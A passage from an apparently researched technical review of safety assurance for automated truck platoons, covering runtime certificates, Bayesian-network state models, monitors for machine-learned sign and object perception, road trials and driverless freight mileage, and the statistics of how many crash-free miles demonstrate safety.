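| C2 | 4.0 / 3.9 m | 47 / 50 | Yes | S2 |
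| C3 | 6.0 / 5.9 m | 37 / 30 | Yes | S1 |
| C4 | 1.8 / 1.9 m | 37 / 30 | Yes | S4 |
| C5 | 4.2 / 4.4 m | 77 / 70 | Yes | S3 |
| C6 | 5.5 / 6.2 m | 48 / 50 | No | S5 |

(The paper's text describes C2 as a speeding case, but its tables agree that the speed is legal and the gap too short.)

The network assigned every case to the state that the definitions require. This shows that the logic works as intended, but not that the states and limits are right. For instance, the safe distance is the same at 37 and 77 mph. In C6, the speed limit is unconfirmed and the two distances also differ by 0.7 m, so the case does not show whether either problem alone would lead to S5. The definition of S4 is also odd, because the danger of a collision at a given speed does not depend on the speed limit. By these definitions, a vehicle 1.8 m behind its leader has to brake to a stop if it is speeding, but only has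 to slow down if its speed is legal.

#### Choosing an action from probabilities

In a further example, Kabir and colleagues entered probabilities instead of exact values, such as an 80 per cent chance that the speed was within the limit. The network gave 53 per cent to S0, "safe, continue", and 26 per cent to S5, "cannot verify". S1 received 13 per cent, S2 6 per cent, S3 1 per cent and S4 nothing. (The figures add up to 99 per cent, presumably because of rounding.)

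Under Kabir and colleagues' rule, the vehicle acts on the most probable state, so it continues at the short gap. They suggest choosing the more dangerous state only when two states are about equally probable.

The most probable state is not always the best basis for action, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let *C* be the cost of continuing when the vehicle should have opened the gap, and *G* the cost of opening the gap when it was safe to continue. Ignoring the other four states, the expected cost of continuing is 0.26 × *C*, and that of opening the gap is 0.53 × *G*. Opening the gap is better if

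*C* / *G* > 0.53 / 0.26 ≈ 2.

Opening the gap is therefore the better choice if wrongly continuing is more than about twice as bad as wrongly opening it. An unnecessary gap wastes a little fuel and time, while a gap that is too short can lead to a collision.

A vehicle may be far enough back even if it cannot verify its gap, and most short gaps do no harm unless the vehicle ahead brakes hard. If the gap were too short in one out of ten unverifiable cases, driving on with such a gap would have to be about 20 times as bad as opening it unnecessarily. A developer would have to estimate these figures, but the highest-probability rule does not use them. The input probabilities also need evidence, especially if they come from image classifiers.

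### Objections and replies

A runtime monitor needs its own safety assurance because, if it wrongly confirms that a safety condition is met, a truck can stay too close to the one ahead. Reich and colleagues require a monitor to meet the same integrity level as the hazard it guards against, which is ASIL D in their example. Schneider, Reich and colleagues argue that conventional methods are good enough for ConSerts because the logic is so simple. This is convincing for the logic but less so for the measurements. If the driven wheels spin on ice, a speed calculated from the engine is too high, and sensors on those wheels give the same wrong speed. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) advises developers to look for experimental data on how failures are related rather than assume they are independent.

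The response to an alarm can also do more harm than the fault. Rushby describes an Airbus A300 whose displays went blank in 1997 while the pilots were recovering from a loss of control. The display system had treated a real roll rate of more than 40 degrees a second as implausible and reset itself. In a platoon, a false alarm that triggered full braking would endanger the truck behind. Opening the gap gently reduces this risk, but the trucks then take longer to separate, which matters if the alarm is genuine.

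Kabir and colleagues assume that designers can foresee every state the system may enter, and ConSerts cover only the variants that engineers have written down. For all other cases, engineers can add a default that makes a truck stop platooning if it has no valid guarantee. This default helps only when an unexpected situation makes a condition fail, so it misses situations that are dangerous even though all the conditions hold, as with SafeCOP's 5 m gap. Rushby's monitoring for unusual behaviour might catch some of these, but only if the danger changes something that the truck measures before the emergency.

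A partner's evidence may be wrong because of a faulty sensor, an outdated certificate or an attack. The follower can check some of it by comparing its own distance measurement with the leader's, as in Kabir and colleagues' example, or the leader's reported speed with its own radar data. It cannot check the leader's tyres or brakes this way. Kabir and colleagues assume secure communication, so they do not address attacks. A digital signature would show who sent a message and that nobody had altered it, but the measurement in the message could still be wrong.

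Rushby describes certification as ultimately a human judgement, and an authority may be unable to delegate that judgement to a truck. Supporters of ConSerts can answer that people still make the judgement before release, when they examine the argument and approve every variant, and that the truck only determines which variant applies. This answer fits the view of Bloomfield and colleagues that, before deployment, people need confidence in how vehicles will adapt afterwards.

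The answer is weaker for a partner that did not exist when the authority gave its approval. Müller limits certification to a specific technical platform and calls for new integration tests if the computer or radio technology changes. He also says an authority can issue a certificate only if practical tests demonstrate the adapted behaviour in every conceivable situation of the cooperation. Applied strictly, this requirement would bring back much of the testing that runtime certificates are meant to avoid. Müller expects to reduce the work by reusing modules that have already passed their tests, such as a speed check. How much work this saves depends on whether authorities accept a module's test results with one partner as evidence for another, which legal duties to monitor vehicles after release do not settle.

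### Progress towards use on the road

The platooning examples have not moved far beyond the laboratory. Reich and colleagues showed how to derive the certificates for an industrial case study, and Medawar and colleagues presented initial results. Müller implemented his contracts and tested them in a detailed simulation of networked off-road vehicles. The real vehicles existed, but for legal reasons they were not ready for practical use.

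*Dynamic Safety Certification* (Möhrle, 2020) presented two versions of the process at the end of the research project CrESt. The version for adaptable factories keeps a safety engineer involved, since a factory can wait for an engineer to approve a new arrangement of machines. The version for platoons is fully automated because trucks that meet on a motorway can't wait for approval, so an authority has to accept more automation for platoons than for factories.

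Runtime monitoring of single vehicles is more developed. Aslam and colleagues ran their monitor on a real delivery vehicle on a closed site, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists a 2021 standard from ASTM International for keeping aircraft with complex functions within safe limits. Neither the trial nor the standard involves vehicles from different manufacturers exchanging guarantees.

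By 2024, none of these projects had reported an authority accepting a ConSert for a platoon on a public road, though there may have been trials since. That year, Schneider, Reich and colleagues wrote that work on combining these methods into a whole was "still just at the beginning", and named the lack of shared formats and protocols as a significant obstacle. An operator whose trucks all come from one manufacturer could start without a common format, but it also has the least need for runtime certificates, because the manufacturer can test many of its own combinations in advance.

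## Tests of machine-learned perception outside its training data

Part of the evidence for a runtime certificate can come from a camera. For example, a follower may have to read a speed sign to check that its speed is legal, usually with a neural network. Engineers train the network on thousands of labelled photographs instead of writing rules for recognising, say, a 60 km/h sign. Training adjusts the network's internal values until it classifies nearly all of the photographs correctly.

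### Misreadings without a fault

A trained network can misread a sign even when the camera, computer and program all work as built, so this is a SOTIF problem. During training, the network learns the features that separate the known classes and may ignore everything else. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) describes a classifier that can only tell cars from trucks. If a dog shares the features that distinguish trucks, the classifier may label it a truck with high confidence.

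The dog is an out-of-distribution input because it differs statistically from the training data. On the road, such an input could be a sign half covered by snow or an unusually dark image.

Classifier errors carry over to any certificate that relies on the classifier. Suppose a follower passes a 30 km/h sign at 40 km/h and the classifier reads the sign as 80. The condition "speed within the limit" then evaluates as true, and the truck receives a guarantee it should not have, even though every later step in the logic is correct. Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, in *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, call this driving with "false assurance".

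A runtime monitor can look for unfamiliar images, but a classifier may read an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar one wrongly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with small pictures of animals and vehicles. The classifier was right for 93.7 per cent of the original pictures and 80.4 per cent of slightly brightened ones. A monitor that rejected every brightened picture would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. If it accepted all the originals, it would accept the 6.3 per cent that the classifier got wrong. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging a monitor by how many errors it catches.

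### A classifier that estimates its own uncertainty

In the six-state network for a two-vehicle platoon, another vehicle or a roadside unit had to confirm the speed limit. *Runtime Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gautam, Gheraibia and colleagues, 2021) took a first step towards replacing this confirmation with a camera. Its classifier outputs a speed limit and an estimate of how likely that output is to be correct.

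The computer runs the same image through the network several times, each time switching off a random 20 per cent of the artificial neurons in certain layers. Results that vary widely indicate high uncertainty. An extra output estimates the uncertainty caused by noise in the image. The computer adds the two uncertainties and uses a statistical curve to convert the sum into a probability that the reading is correct.

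Gautam and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of about 50,000 photographs of 43 kinds of sign. It read at least 90 per cent of the test images correctly. They then ran eight cases through the platoon model. The speed limit was certain in the A cases, while in the B cases the gap and speed were acceptable and only the probability that the limit was valid changed.

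| Case | Gap measured by follower / leader | Safe distance | Speed / limit (mph) | Limit valid | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5.0 / 5.5 m | 4 m | 55 / 50 | 100% | S1, slow to the limit (100%) |
| A2 | 3.0 / 3.5 m | 4 m | 45 / 50 | 100% | S2, widen the gap (100%) |
| A3 | 3.0 / 3.5 m | 4 m | 55 / 50 | 100% | S3, do both (100%) |
| A4 | 2.0 / 2.5 m | 4 m | 55 / 50 | 100% | S4, brake to a stop (100%) |
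| B1 | 5.0 / 4.0 m | 2 m | 40 / 50 | 100% | S0, continue (100%) |
| B2 | 5.0 / 4.0 m | 2 m | 40 / 50 | 70% | S0, continue (70%) |
| B3 | 5.0 / 4.0 m | 2 m | 40 / 50 | 40% | S5, switch to ACC (60%) |
| B4 | 5.0 / 4.0 m | 2 m | 40 / 50 | 0% | S5, switch to ACC (100%) |

The model's output changes with uncertainty about the sign, but in the B cases it only repeats the classifier's probability. A 70 per cent chance that the limit is valid becomes a 70 per cent chance of S0. Under the original network's highest-probability rule, the vehicle would also continue if that chance were 51 per cent.

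Gautam and colleagues took only the speed limit and its validity from the classifier and made up all the other inputs. They checked the uncertainty estimates on photographs from the same benchmark as the training images, so the experiment doesn't show how the estimates behave for unfamiliar signs. Li and colleagues argue that such estimates measure uncertainty about which known class an object belongs to, and that this uncertainty can be low even when the object belongs to none of them. They find that Bayesian methods, which include the repeated runs used by Gautam and colleagues, do not solve this problem.

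### Comparing new images with the training images

SafeML compares the data that a classifier receives on the road with the data used to train it. The original version, described in *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020), collects a batch of new inputs and calculates how far their distribution is from that of the training data. The system accepts the classifier's output if the difference is small and can ask a person to take over if it is large.

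Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues adapted the method to traffic signs. Their classifier misread 15 of 450 test images of the 60 km/h sign. They used batches of 15 images and assumed that the driver would have enough time to decide what to do. They acknowledge that a batch-based method may respond too slowly to a sudden change. For vehicles without a steering wheel, they suggest remote control, which also involves delays.

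The batch may also have to be much larger. SafeML does not specify how many samples are needed or what alarm threshold to use. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) developed a way to calculate both in *Keep your Distance*. They tested it in a driving simulator on a classifier that sorted driving styles into safe, moderate and dangerous. The calculation gave 91 samples, which they increased to 120, or four seconds of data at 30 frames a second. A truck at 90 km/h travels 100 m in that time and may already have passed the sign.

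The simulator test was also lenient, because a batch counted as misclassified only if the classifier got all 120 samples wrong. Even so, the balance between correct and false alarms was much worse for dangerous driving than for moderate driving.

#### The Wasserstein distance and the p-value

Many SafeML studies measure the difference with the Wasserstein distance. The brightness values in an image can be pictured as a heap of sand spread along a scale from dark to bright, and the values in the training images as a second heap. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by how far it moves.

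To find the distance between two lists of equal length, the computer can sort both and average the differences between values in the same position. If an image has the brightness values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the training data have 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the distance is 0.2.

To judge whether 0.2 is unusual, the computer draws many random samples from the available data (a bootstrap) and measures how far each one lies from the training data as a whole. The p-value is the share of samples that lie at least as far away as the new image. If 3 out of 1,000 do, the p-value is 0.003, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.01 would flag the image as unfamiliar. The p-value describes how unusual the image is, so 0.003 does not mean that the classifier has a 0.3 per cent chance of being right.

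### An unfamiliar-input monitor in a platoon model

In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues connected a SafeML monitor to a Bayesian network for a platoon. They trained a classifier on 80 per cent of the German sign images. The monitor compares each new image with the training images of the class that the classifier chose, because the true class is unknown on the road. It tests the red, green and blue channels separately and gives the Bayesian network a single yes-or-no result.

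Arshadizadeh and colleagues redefined the six states. S0 is "fully safe", S1 is safe with some uncertainty, and S2 to S4 represent increasing danger, from a warning to high risk. In S5, "critical ML failure", the classifier's output is unreliable and the vehicle should switch to ACC.

The monitor was applied to signs that the classifier had misread. Detailed results are shown for a dark, partly hidden 70 km/h sign read as 60 and an 80 km/h sign read as 120. For both signs, the p-values for all three colours were zero to four decimal places, far below the threshold.

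They then ran six cases without the monitor and ten with it. In all of them, both vehicles measured a gap of 6 m, more than the required 5 m. The 16 cases produced only four different sets of probabilities, depending on whether the monitor had flagged the image and whether the vehicle was exceeding the limit the classifier had read.

| Image flagged? | Speed compared with the limit as read | S0 | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
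|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, or no monitor | Within | 42.5% | 13.7% | 11.7% | 15.1% | 12.9% | 4.1% |
| No, or no monitor | Above | 10.2% | 9.0% | 20.5% | 31.8% | 24.6% | 4.0% |
| Yes | Within | 2.4% | 2.9% | 6.4% | 12.5% | 21.7% | 54.1% |
| Yes | Above | 3.0% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 17.6% | 22.8% | 42.5% |

In one case, a vehicle travelled at 40 km/h past a 30 km/h sign that the classifier misread as 80 km/h. Without a flag, the model would have treated this speed as legal and made "fully safe" the most likely state, with a probability of 42 per cent. The flag reduced that probability to 2 per cent and raised the probability of S5 to 54 per cent. S5 reached 54 per cent in six of the eight flagged cases, although the model classed the speed and gap as normal.

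#### Weaknesses of the experiment

The designers of a Bayesian network choose how strongly each input affects the result, so the 54 per cent reflects those choices and is not a measured failure rate. The 42 per cent should also be read with care, because the model gives "fully safe" the same probability when the classifier reads the sign correctly, the speed is legal and the gap is long enough. Gautam and colleagues' model gave 100 per cent in a similar situation.

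The data for the comparison without the monitor are confusing. One supposed misreading has a vehicle at 80 km/h and a limit of 30 km/h, but lists the true sign as 80 km/h. Another has a 60 km/h sign and a limit of 60 km/h. The model's structure still supports the main point, since the model has no input for the true sign and cannot detect a misreading by itself.

A more serious gap is that Arshadizadeh and colleagues do not report an overall false-alarm rate. They selected images that the classifier had misread, whereas a truck would mostly encounter signs that the classifier reads correctly. Two of the eight flagged cases were correct readings of an 80 km/h sign. The researchers also mention occasional missed errors but do not say how many.

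When a classifier makes few errors, most of a monitor's alarms could be false even if it rarely flags a correct reading. Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues' classifier read about 98 per cent of test signs correctly, so it would misread about 20 in every 1,000. If a monitor caught all 20 but also flagged 5 per cent of the correct readings, it would raise 69 alarms, 49 of them false.

The rate also depends on the flagging rule, which Arshadizadeh and colleagues describe inconsistently. Their formula flags an image if at least one colour has a p-value of 0.01 or less. In the text below the formula, they first require all three colours to deviate and then only one. If each colour has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on a familiar image, the formula would flag between 1 and 3 per cent of familiar images, depending on how closely the colours vary together. The rule requiring all three colours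 to deviate would flag at most 1 per cent.

It is also unclear what the bootstrap samples consist of. A single photograph usually has a narrower range of brightness than thousands of photographs combined. If each sample mixes pixels from many training images, almost any single image could look unusual, including one the classifier labels correctly. Running the monitor on all the correctly labeled test images would show whether this happens.

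The study took place entirely in simulation and did not measure real-time performance.

#### Whether the switch to ACC is harmless

Arshadizadeh and colleagues call the response to a false alarm "non-disruptive", which may be true of a single switch at low speed but is doubtful for a close platoon on a motorway. The follower is too close for ACC until it has dropped back, as after a radio failure. At 90 km/h, a follower that starts 6 m behind and drives 2 m/s slower than the vehicle ahead takes 12 s to reach a time gap of 1.2 s. Followers with the same software may all flag the same sign and drop back together. Once the alarm ends, the platoon has to close up again, and another doubtful sign may restart the cycle.

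ACC is also poorly suited to this problem because it keeps a distance but does not determine the speed limit, so the truck may continue at an illegal speed after the switch. The radio still works and could support the short gap while the follower gets the limit from a map or the lead truck. In ENSEMBLE's design for driverless followers, the lead driver sets the speed, so the followers would not need to read speed signs.

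### Four ways to use an uncertain estimate

A platoon can adjust the gap between vehicles in proportion to the uncertainty in its perception. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, using a controller that keeps a safe distance between two vehicles. A machine-learned component estimates the grip under the leading vehicle. The dangerous error is to underestimate this grip, because the leader can then brake harder than the follower expects.

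Without an estimate, the follower must assume the highest possible grip, a friction coefficient of 1.1. Groß and colleagues compare four designs, or patterns, that use the estimate while limiting the risk that it is too low:

- An **uncertainty supervisor** receives one estimate and its uncertainty. If the uncertainty is too high, it uses the worst-case value of 1.1 instead.
- An **adaptive uncertainty supervisor** does the same but changes the acceptable uncertainty to suit the situation.
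- A **safety margin selector** receives the probabilities of all possible values and chooses one high enough that the true grip is very unlikely to exceed it.
- An **adaptive safety margin selector** combines this choice with a changing limit.

The simulated vehicles drove at 60 to 80 km/h. The results are averages over an assumed mix of weather and driving conditions.

| Method | Gap with a 0.1 s reaction time | Reduction | Gap with a 0.8 s reaction time |
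|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case grip | 14.67 m | – | 33.35 m |
| Estimate with one fixed uncertainty for all situations | 13.73 m | 6% | 32.41 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.65 m | 14% | 31.33 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.31 m | 16% | 30.99 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.64 m | 27% | 29.32 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.36 m | 29% | 29.04 m |

The safety margin selectors perform best because they use more of the available information. Suppose the estimated friction is 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the acceptable risk is one in a million. If the errors follow a bell curve, the selector adds 4.75 standard deviations and uses about 0.9. With an estimate of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the same calculation gives nearly 1.4. This is above the physical limit, so the method uses 1.1 instead and provides no benefit. Groß and colleagues' simulation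 also showed no benefit.

The adaptive designs accept a risk of one in 100,000 when a driver is supervising and one in a million otherwise. In the simulation, a driver supervised half the time. A driverless follower would always need the stricter limit, so it would lose the benefit of the looser one.

Reaction time affects the required gap much more than the choice of pattern does. The best pattern shortens the gap by 4.3 m at either reaction time, while reacting in 0.1 s instead of 0.8 s shortens it by 18.7 m. If a false alarm switches a follower from fast radio-based braking to a mode that takes 0.8 s to react, the required gap grows by more than four times the amount the best pattern shortens it.

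The reductions also depend on the follower's brakes. Judging by the distances, the simulated follower appears to brake at about 6.4 m/s² in all weather. At the friction value of 0.41 that Groß and colleagues assume for snow, it could brake at only about 4 m/s².

All four patterns need a trustworthy uncertainty estimate, and the simulation assumed one. A developer would need about three million independent cases without a dangerous error to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk of such an error is at most one in a million. Successive measurements on the same road are not independent, and Groß and colleagues leave this problem unresolved.

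### Missed objects in recorded driving

Overlooking a vehicle or person is usually more dangerous than misreading a speed sign. It is also harder to notice, because the software may produce no uncertain result to examine when it misses an object.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a monitor for perception errors on nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings. The monitored software detects objects using a laser scanner. The monitor summarises the activity inside the software's neural network over four frames, recorded half a second apart, and estimates whether the software has missed something. The researchers counted a frame as a failure if the software missed at least one road user in a strip 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the vehicle, or placed it more than 3 m from its true position. The software failed in 918 of the 6,019 test frames, or 15 per cent.

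| Failures caught by the monitor | Good frames wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 66% | 37% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

The monitor would raise more than four false alarms for each correct one if it were set to catch 95 per cent of the failures. Even if it were set to catch only half, it would raise a false alarm every two to three seconds on average at two frames a second. A platoon can't widen the gaps between its vehicles that often. Yatbaz and colleagues describe the monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation, rather than a safety mechanism on its own.

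Giving the monitor four frames instead of one helped only a little. When it caught 95 per cent of failures, it wrongly flagged 82 per cent of good frames with one frame and 76 per cent with four. The detector's own confidence scores were worse than guessing at identifying failures, probably because difficult scenes contain more objects, which give more chances of a high score.

These figures don't directly measure crash risk. A missed object at the edge of the strip may never get in the truck's way, and the test doesn't separate such cases from dangerous ones. The test also covers only one detector and one set of recordings, and it includes no platoons.

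Another monitor compares the detector's internal activity with that of a second, general-purpose vision network. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained it to recognise when a detector had missed a person. Without the monitor, the detector found 64.3 per cent of the people in a set of ordinary photographs. With the monitor set to reject about 5 per cent of good images, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. This is a large improvement, but the detector still missed about one person in six in those images. The photographs were not driving recordings, and in a separate set showing rain, snow and fog, the detector found only 71.4 per cent of the people in accepted images.

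A strict limit on false alarms can also make a simple monitor miss nearly all unsafe cases. In the driving simulations in *EvoEye* (2026), with false alarms limited to a rate of 1 per cent, a monitor based on time to collision caught none of the unsafe cases in one setting and 1.6 per cent in another.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines a monitor that flags unfamiliar scenes with one that flags disagreement between perception models. Both detected the intended problems in a first evaluation, which was qualitative and tested each monitor separately. Performance measurements and tests on public roads were still to come.

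Monitors can be more reliable when the change lasts longer than a single image. Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, trained a network on computer-generated road scenes at dawn and tested whether a monitor could distinguish them from scenes in other seasons, weather and times of day. The results for the two groups overlapped on single images, but averaging over 50 images separated them completely. At five images a second, this took 10 s, during which a truck at 90 km/h travels 250 m. That delay may be acceptable when fog is thickening slowly and the platoon has time to open its gaps, but it is too long when the detector has just missed a pedestrian or a vehicle.

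## Road trials and driverless freight

The perception tests used photographs, recordings and simulated scenes, and none involved a real platoon. Engineers have tested platoons on public roads, but almost always with a driver in every truck. Driverless trucks now haul freight in the United States, but each one drives alone. How strongly the platoon trials or the freight runs support the safety of driverless following trucks depends on who was on board and how close together the trucks drove.

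### Platoons on public roads

In September 2021, ENSEMBLE demonstrated its platooning system on seven trucks, one from each of seven European brands, with a driver in every cab. CORDIS reports that the project tested the trucks on closed tracks and in ordinary traffic. ENSEMBLE's brochure *Multibrand Truck Platooning* describes driverless followers "only on theoretical terms" and says they are expected to start in confined areas.

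The demonstration is good evidence that trucks from rival manufacturers can form a platoon over a shared radio protocol, but only weak evidence about driverless platoons, because the 1.5 s gap still gave drivers time to intervene.

ENSEMBLE also found that cars joining a motorway at low speed merge into long platoons, such as those with seven trucks. At 80 km/h with 1.5 s gaps, seven 16.5 m trucks stretch over about 315 m. A car doing 60 km/h on the slip road needs 57 s to let them all pass and covers almost 950 m in that time. Few slip roads are that long, so a driver who can't speed up has to merge between two trucks. The system widens the gap when it detects such a car, but ENSEMBLE still advises against long platoons near motorway entries.

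Peloton Technology, a Californian company, tried to sell platooning to ordinary fleets. Its system linked two trucks and controlled the speed of the rear one, while a driver in each truck steered. In a 2013 test on a motorway in Utah, the trucks drove 11 m apart at 103 km/h, a time gap of about 0.4 s. At that distance, the automation had to handle hard braking alone, even though both trucks had drivers.

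Peloton's control centre approved each pair of trucks to drive in a specific order, and only on suitable roads in suitable weather and traffic. The order matters because the trucks need a much shorter gap when the one with weaker brakes leads. Peloton planned a commercial launch for 2017, postponed it to the end of 2018 and closed in the summer of 2021. Its early tests covered about 15,000 miles, far too few to estimate how often serious crashes happen.

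A trial backed by the Japanese government came closer to driverless following. In February 2021, three trucks travelled along part of the Shin-Tomei expressway at about 80 km/h, roughly 9 m apart. A person drove the lead truck. The two following trucks had empty driver's seats, with safety staff in the passenger seats.

The staff could do little if the truck ahead braked hard, because at that distance a follower that did not respond would hit a truck braking at 5 m/s² after 1.9 s. A short run on one expressway shows that the technology can work at a gap of commercial interest, but it gives no useful estimate of the failure rate.

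| Trial | People on board | Distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peloton, Utah, 2013 | Driver in both trucks | 11 m | 0.4 s |
| EDDI, Germany, from 2018 | Driver in both trucks | 15 to 21 m | 0.7 to 0.9 s |
| Shin-Tomei, Japan, February 2021 | Driver in the lead truck, safety staff in the passenger seats of the followers | 9 m | 0.4 s |
| ENSEMBLE, September 2021 | Driver in every truck | About 33 m at 80 km/h | 1.5 s |

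### Single driverless trucks

Aurora, an American developer of automated driving systems, began hauling freight without a driver in Texas at the end of April 2025. Its trucks covered more than 20,000 driverless miles in the first two months, all in daylight and clear weather, according to its *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025). They began driving at night in July. The driverless total passed 100,000 miles in early October, according to the *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), and 250,000 in January 2026, according to the *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). On a call in July 2026, Aurora (2026) told investors that the total had reached nearly 440,000 miles (about 710,000 km) by the end of June.

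The routes cross the warm south of the country, including Fort Worth to El Paso and Dallas to Laredo. TipRanks' *Aurora Innovation's Earnings Call* (2025) reports that Aurora postponed its validation for rain and heavy wind to January 2026. If the company kept to that date, its trucks drove more than half of the mileage before they were validated for rain. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) announced a software release for heavier rain and for all types of road works on its motorway routes. Driving on these routes provides almost no evidence about safety on ice and snow, the conditions in which Lu and colleagues most want a human in the lead truck.

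#### Who was in the cab

Many of these "driverless" trucks had a person on board. The truck maker Paccar asked for an observer because of concern over prototype parts, according to Trucking Dive. Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) reports that Aurora did not consider the observer necessary. In May 2026, Aurora was still preparing to drop the observer. Its total had risen from 100,000 miles in October 2025 to 370,000 in April 2026, so observers were probably on board for at least 60 per cent of the 440,000 miles.

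Because the automation did the driving, these miles are stronger evidence than miles with a supervising driver. They would be stronger still if Aurora stated how often, if ever, an observer had to act, but its May letter doesn't include that figure.

In July 2026, Aurora introduced a second fleet, which uses a different truck model and has nobody behind the wheel. The company had five driverless trucks in autumn 2025, and expected to have 20 to 25 by the end of September 2026 and 200 by the end of that year. Most of the mileage therefore comes from a few trucks, which are a small sample of the differences in brakes and tyres that matter so much in a platoon.

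#### Collisions and supervised miles

Aurora reports no collisions "attributed" to its system, which does not rule out collisions that the company blames on others. Those collisions also matter for platoons, because a following truck that cannot stop in time causes harm even if the driver who cut in and braked hard was at fault. A developer would need data on every collision, including the gap, speed and braking of each vehicle, to judge what the same event would have done to a platoon.

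Larger mileage figures usually include miles supervised by a person. Aurora had driven more than 5.3 million commercial miles by the end of April 2026, of which about 7 per cent were driverless. Lu and colleagues report that PlusAI, another developer, claims more than six million miles of autonomous driving, but they do not say how many of those were driverless.

Aurora's competitor Kodiak hauls sand for the oil industry in the Permian Basin without drivers. Lu and colleagues call a similar Aurora contract the first on public roads, which suggests that Kodiak's trucks have mainly used private roads. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that the two companies received the state's first permits to test autonomous trucks in August 2026. Testing there begins with a driver on board. Aurora's system also drives Volvo trucks, which Aurora (2026) says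 are due to start running without a driver in early 2027.

#### What the safety cases cover

Aurora has published the framework of its safety case. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles drive proficiently, remain safe when something fails, improve continuously, and withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy. Aurora has not published most of the evidence for these claims.

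A platoon could reuse this structure but would need new evidence for most of it. A single truck that detects a fault can slow down and pull over, but a platooning truck may first have to warn the truck 7.5 m behind it, over a radio link that could be part of the fault. Protection against misuse would have to cover false braking messages from another vehicle.

Evidence about individual components applies to platoons more easily. For example, Lu and colleagues describe how Waabi duplicates the power supply, steering, braking and computing in its trucks and monitors them for faults. A following truck needs the same protection, but a spare braking circuit does not make its brakes as strong as those of the truck ahead.

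### What single trucks reveal about platoons

Aurora's published mileage comes from trucks driving alone, which set their own distance from the vehicle ahead and need no V2V data to stop in time. It is therefore not evidence that a truck can follow another at a gap of 0.3 s.

Aurora's new laser scanner has a range of one kilometre, which the company says gives a truck more than 34 s to react at motorway speeds. In a platoon, the trailer 7.5 m ahead blocks most of a following truck's view, so the truck depends on the leader to detect distant obstacles. It also has only a fraction of a second to respond when the leader brakes.

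One fault can also affect several trucks. A truck driving by itself may run off the road if it misjudges the grip on a wet bend. In a platoon of three trucks with the same software, all three are likely to make that mistake within seconds of one another, and the third may also hit the first two. A crash rate per truck does not capture this, because it treats truck failures as independent.

The record of driverless freight is relevant to platoons that break up, because a truck that can already deliver freight alone could continue if a red light separated it from its leader. Separation would then no longer take the following truck outside its operational design domain (ODD), provided that it can drive alone on the same route and in the same weather.

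Driverless trucks that operate alone weaken the commercial case for platooning. Fleet owners want driverless followers mainly to save wages, and a truck that drives alone saves the same wages without the short gap or the lead driver. Savings in fuel and road space would then have to justify the extra risk of platooning.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose that fatal crashes happen at a constant average rate *r* per mile and independently of one another. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is then

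*P* = e^(−*rn*).

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *r*, the developer needs enough crash-free miles that such a record would occur at most 5 per cent of the time if the true rate were *r* or higher. Setting *P* to 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, which is very nearly 3, so

*n* = 3 / *r*.

At one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for all American road traffic, this comes to 300 million miles. Motorways have fewer fatal crashes per mile than other roads, so a fair comparison for freight trucks would use a lower rate and require more miles.

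Aurora says each of its trucks for the haulier Werner is on track to drive more than 225,000 miles a year. The table applies the formula to fleets of trucks that each drive that far in a year, assuming no fatal crashes.

| Miles without a fatal crash | How a fleet could reach them | Highest rate still plausible, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 440,000 | Aurora's driverless total to June 2026 | 680 |
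| 5.6 million | 25 trucks for a year | 53 |
| 45 million | 200 trucks for a year | 6.7 |
| 225 million | 1,000 trucks for a year | 1.3 |
| 300 million | 200 trucks for almost seven years | 1.0 |

Aurora's trucks have driven too few miles for the mileage alone to show whether they are very safe or rather unsafe, so the figure of 680 does not mean that they are dangerous. A truck averaging 100 fatal crashes per 100 million miles would have a 64 per cent chance of completing 440,000 miles without any.

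A single fatal crash raises the required test distance from 300 million to about 474 million miles. The distance rises much further if the trucks are only slightly safer than the target. If their true rate is 0.8 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a developer would need to test for nearly seven billion miles to have an even chance of showing that the rate is below one per 100 million.

#### Counting miles in a platoon

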